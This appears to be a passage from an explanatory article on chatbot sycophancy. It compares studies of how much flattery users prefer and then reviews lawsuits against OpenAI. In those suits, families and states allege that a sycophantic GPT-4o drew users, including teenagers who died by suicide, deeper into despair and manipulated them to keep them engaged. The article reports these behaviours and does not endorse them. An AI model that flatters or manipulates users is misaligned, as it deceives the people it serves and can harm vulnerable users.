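The findings on whether people want flattery seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the commercial level of flattery with very little, and found that people preferred the sycophantic model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the commercial level with considerably more, and found that people liked the more sycophantic version less. People may well like about as much flattery as they already get. If so, companies have little commercial reason to increase or remove it.

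Current models still flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of the 102 other models, from 17 companies, and they found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. That may be true, but the wider comparison gives no reason to think the industry has solved the problem. The comparison also used only opening messages, so it could not show how models behave after hours of conversation.

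### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and drawn him deeper into despair, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). These claims concern GPT-4o as a whole, in use since May 2024, not just the update that OpenAI withdrew.

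A California court began coordinating 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of them concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after the rollback.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states following on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want courts to impose penalties and order changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by pointing to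 its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

A central question in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. If the court rules that ChatGPT is a product, how OpenAI weighed user approval against its testers' doubts could become relevant evidence.
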